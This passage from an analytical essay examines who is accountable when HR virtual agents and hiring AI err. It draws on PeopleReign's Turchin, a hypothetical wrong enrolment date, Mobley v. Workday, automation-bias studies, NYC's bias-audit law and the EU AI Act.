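The customer's administrator controls the settings, and is usually the person who already runs its ServiceNow or Workday system. Turchin said the job needs no training in data science. Priya can ask for a live agent, but she can't change the thresholds, search permissions or citation settings. A live agent is probably all she needs for a broken printer. If an automated rule has refused her leave, a live agent can help only if the company lets the agent overrule it.

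Most of what PeopleReign automates carries lower stakes than the hiring and loan decisions Turchin uses to argue for his principles, so a virtual agent that handles password and benefits questions well is weak evidence that the same controls would be enough for hiring. Routine questions can still have serious consequences. In the United States, an employee who misses open enrolment because she was given the wrong date may have to wait a year to change her health plan, though Turchin used open enrolment as an example of a subject with less at stake. PeopleReign is also automating more kinds of work. The June 2026 release lists leave requests and offboarding among the processes that Workflows can automate, and an offboarding mistake could lock a current employee out of their accounts.

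## Who is accountable, and what vendors owe users

Asked in the Aithos interview who is responsible for AI's wrong decisions, Turchin replied, "The answer is always the human." According to PeopleReign's write-up, his reasons are that people write the algorithms, generate the data and decide when to deploy the system. Unlike his remarks about earthworms and pattern matching, this argument doesn't depend on AI being unintelligent, because even if a system outperformed every HR specialist, people would still have built it and chosen to switch it on.

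Deciding to deploy an AI system is the strongest of the three reasons to hold someone accountable for it, because whoever makes that decision could have refused. Generating its data is the weakest, because an employee whose old help-desk tickets were used to train a model can hardly be held responsible for what the vendor did with them.

### Names, birthdays and pronouns

Turchin's objection to humanising AI follows from this view. He tells employers not to give software a name, a birth certificate or a human pronoun, and in the same answer asks them to get comfortable saying that only the human is accountable. An HR manager who writes "our benefits software gave you the wrong date", instead of blaming a nonexistent "Ava" for the mistake, invites the employee to ask who runs the software. Turchin also thinks, though he offered no evidence, that treating AI as a member of staff makes workers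 anxious about their jobs and gives them unrealistic expectations of the software.

His language was different in 2021, when he advised listeners of Software Engineering Daily to prepare for careers in which "your colleagues will be machines". A white paper from PeopleReign, apparently written in 2022, described the virtual agent as an "intelligent peer".

The first phrase is fairly easy to reconcile with his present view. In the same answer, Turchin reserved judgement, empathy and coaching for people, and predicted that millions of them would find work monitoring automated decisions. By "colleague" he seems to have meant something that helps. "Peer" is harder to defend, since a peer has equal standing and normally answers for their own work. The white paper has no byline, so the phrase may not be his, but it is his company's marketing. He used "colleague" again in his October 2025 keynote.

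### Which human?

Suppose Priya asks the virtual agent when open enrolment closes. It tells her 21 November, but the deadline is 14 November. She misses it and has to keep the wrong health plan for a year.

The model maker is partly at fault if the right date was in the document and its language model gave a different one. But the model maker knew nothing about this employer's benefits or the consequences of a wrong date.

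The vendor connected the model to the employer's documents and designed the confidence score. If the software gave the wrong date a score of 92%, an 85% threshold would not have stopped it. The vendor may also stay involved after the sale. In its white paper, PeopleReign promises that its data scientists will keep monitoring a customer's models and tuning them for "maximum call deflection", which means sending as few requests as possible to live agents. A vendor that tunes for that target shares responsibility for the wrong answers a live agent would have caught.

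The employer chose the product, supplied the documents and set the threshold. If it left last year's benefits page online, or lowered the threshold to save on calls, it bears most of the blame. The employer is also best placed to ask the insurer to let Priya enrol late.

Priya relied on the answer. She could have opened the cited policy, but she had no control over the threshold, and Turchin wants employees to go to the virtual agent first. He told Software Engineering Daily that the employee "can't get penalized if the virtual agent isn't sufficient". He was explaining why the product hands requests to live agents, but the same principle would mean not penalizing Priya for relying on the answer.

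Under "always the human", the other three can't blame the software, but Priya still doesn't know which of them has to put things right. It would probably be most workable for the employer to answer to her and then settle with the vendor under their contract, because she has no contract with the vendor or the model maker.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in San Francisco is drawing a similar line between vendor and employer in a hiring case. Derek Mobley sued Workday, an HR software company, in 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening software and that all of them turned him down. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he claims that Workday acted as an "agent" of his prospective employers, not that it was one itself.

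The court let that theory go forward in July 2024. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains the limit the court set. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in the hiring decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly did a recruiter's work by rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

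In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim nationwide, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at that stage as a low bar. The group is limited to people whose applications went through Workday AI features that the employer had switched on, so it excludes anyone screened purely on the employer's own criteria.

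Judge Rita Lin widened the case in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California law can apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, the kind of input that counted against Maria in the earlier example. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools assess only job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

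The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday filed its opposition to a full class action on 10 November 2026, and the hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

So far, the vendor may have to answer for what its own AI does, and the employer for the criteria it chose. By that reasoning, PeopleReign would be responsible for a badly calibrated confidence score, and the employer for a reckless threshold. This is only an analogy, because the agent theory comes from discrimination law and a wrong enrolment date isn't discrimination.

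The case also shows that evidence can be hard to get. The court ruled in May 2026 that Workday's bias tests of one tool were privileged, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In July it found that Workday didn't possess its customers' applicant data, which is stored in accounts Workday isn't free to open at will. Strydom concludes that employers can't count on a vendor's tests to defend their decisions and will need their own evidence.

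### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Turchin's advice to assume that AI will make mistakes depends on people catching those mistakes. He told UC Today that people must be "more vigilant about reviewing" what AI tools produce. In the same article, Ray Eitel-Porter, co-author of *Governing the Machine*, warned of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. He expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more accurate.

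In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well reviewers resist biased recommendations. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and showed each a job description and five résumés. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by two to one.

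Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the moderate level from tests of three real language models, and also reversed it to favour the other group. After exclusions they had 1,526 decisions across 16 occupations. These are the results for the high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

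| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants were even-handed when they decided without the AI, but when its recommendations were moderately biased, they copied the bias almost exactly. When the AI recommended only one group, they still followed it about 90% of the time. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even people who rated them as poor.

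University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status. Those participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied the stereotype, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the result is a weak basis for a training programme.

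The experiment probably overstates how far a careful recruiter would defer to the AI. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and because four candidates were equally good, using the AI as a tie-breaker didn't lower the quality of their choices. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study can't show whether people would have caught an obvious error. Still, close calls are common in hiring, and they are where bias is hardest to spot in a single decision.

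A newer study of professionals is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could check a list of AI recommendations or skip it and search the CV database themselves. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender. For each approach, the researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

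For jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list, contacting its top candidates without review would have given a ratio of 0.71. The people recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. The combined ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.81 when recruiters skipped the AI. That last comparison is shaky because recruiters decided when to use the list and may have used it for different kinds of jobs. The ratio also doesn't account for differences in qualifications. But the rise from 0.71 to 0.79 comes from the same set of jobs and suggests that review corrected part of the bias.

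Recruiters at Jobindex looked at an average of 106 CVs per job and could search for alternatives outside the AI's list, whereas participants in the experiment had five résumés and four minutes. Eitel-Porter recommends "cognitive speedbumps", steps that make people think about an output before accepting it. For example, an employer could have reviewers write their own shortlist before they see the AI's. An employer that instead gives reviewers four minutes and calls them accountable can blame them for mistakes but gets little oversight from them. Aylin Caliskan, the experiment's senior author, also doesn't want to place all the responsibility on the people using AI.

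### The standard for vendors

In November 2025 Turchin gave UC Today's readers a list of what to demand from vendors.

Turchin put compliance with regulatory frameworks first. A vendor that keeps up with the rules saves its customers from running software that has become unlawful. But it can't make the customers' own use lawful, because they decide what to do with the output.

Automated redaction removes personal data, such as identity numbers or medical details, before the software stores a message or passes it on. If an employee mentions her diagnosis while asking about counselling, redaction could keep it out of an outside supplier's records. It works best on data with a fixed format, so a filter can recognise a tax number more easily than a phrase like "the only pharmacist in our Leeds office", which identifies someone just as surely.

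Role-based access on each workflow limits who can start it. A payroll manager might be able to change an employee's bank details through the virtual agent, while a contractor can't. This stops people from using the software to get around restrictions that apply to them elsewhere.

Audit reports help the customer find the cause of a mistake and avoid repeating it, though they don't prevent the first one. In Priya's case, a good report would show which document the software used, its confidence score and who last changed the threshold. Turchin didn't specify what the reports should contain, and one that only counts conversations wouldn't help here.

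Blocklists name subjects the virtual agent must not discuss. An employer might block legal advice or rumours of redundancies because even a plausible answer could do harm. Blocking harassment as a topic would be risky unless the software also directed the employee to a person who could help.

Customers also have work to do. Turchin described organisations that stop general-purpose models such as ChatGPT from training on company data and set up teams from IT, legal and security to own the data chain of custody. Verifying ownership at each transfer can prevent a company from passing on data it has no right to share. The record could also show that the enrolment date came from an outdated page. This is the closest he came to saying which people are accountable, though he left HR out of the team.

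Turchin's list mainly protects the employer's data and systems. It contains no test for bias and gives employees no right of appeal. A vendor could meet every item while its software wrongly refused leave to part-time staff more often than to anyone else. Customers could write a bias test and a right of appeal into the contract, including access to the vendor's test results. The Workday case suggests they shouldn't take that access for granted.

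### Data rights and a new kind of regulator

In 2021, Turchin made far more ambitious proposals to van Rijmenam. He called data rights "the new civil rights" because he thought a few technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Tencent, were already "functioning as governments" and deciding what people see and think. He had little faith in legislators because, he said, the companies would be three to seven years ahead by the time legislators understood a technology.

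He therefore urged people to "vote with your data" by using laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to find out what companies hold on them, and by boycotting companies that misuse it. Van Rijmenam pointed out how hard it is to leave a network like WhatsApp. It would be even harder for Priya to boycott the software that handles her health insurance.

Turchin also wanted a public scorecard for every algorithm, like a restaurant's hygiene rating, showing how much weight it gives to each piece of data. That could work for a lender's formula with 20 inputs, but a large language model has billions of internal weights, and an applicant would learn nothing from seeing them. Error rates and selection rates for different groups would be more useful, though someone independent would have to check them.

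Turchin's last proposal was a decentralised counterpart to the US Food and Drug Administration, with authority to decide when companies are using AI responsibly. It would use something like a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, to show what decisions a system made and what data it used. But a permanent record can contain false entries, and it can't stop a bank from using a bad model. The real FDA can keep a drug off the market because legislators gave it that power. Turchin's version would also need legislators to grant it authority, though he had already given up on them.

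### New York City's bias audits

When van Rijmenam suggested that accountancy firms should audit AI, Turchin called it a good idea. New York City passed a law along those lines the same year, which counts against his view that legislators always lag behind. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The audits compare results by sex and race, while Turchin's principles don't include any comparison between groups.

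The law has a large gap, however. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if its score is the only factor, the most important factor or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer can therefore skip the audit by saying that its recruiters make the decisions and the score is just one consideration. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants made the final decisions and still reproduced the AI's bias.

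Enforcement was weak too. The State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A business blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, where the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly routed just three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

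The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says applicants often don't know that AI has screened them. A low number of complaints therefore doesn't mean there are few problems. This supports Turchin's demand for disclosure, but it also shows that a disclosure rule needs inspectors, because applicants can't complain about AI use that an employer hides from them.

The city has since promised improvements. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

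### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than New York's law and assigns duties by role. It classes AI as high-risk if it is used to screen applicants, decide promotions or dismissals, or monitor workers' performance. The "provider", usually the vendor, must manage risks, examine its data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The "deployer", here the employer, must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell workers before using the system. The Act also names automation bias as something overseers need to be aware of.

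These rules would partly answer the "which human" question, but mostly for more serious decisions than Priya's. A virtual agent that only answers questions about enrolment dates probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but software that decides who gets promoted would. An employee denied a promotion could ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision. The right to contest a decision comes from the GDPR, which Turchin praised for giving people access to their data. That right applies to significant decisions made solely by automated means, so an employer may try to avoid it by adding even a cursory human review.

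An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk employment systems to 2 December 2027. The EU had already announced its risk-based approach when van Rijmenam described it to Turchin in 2021. The duties will therefore take effect more than six years after the announcement, roughly the delay Turchin predicted.
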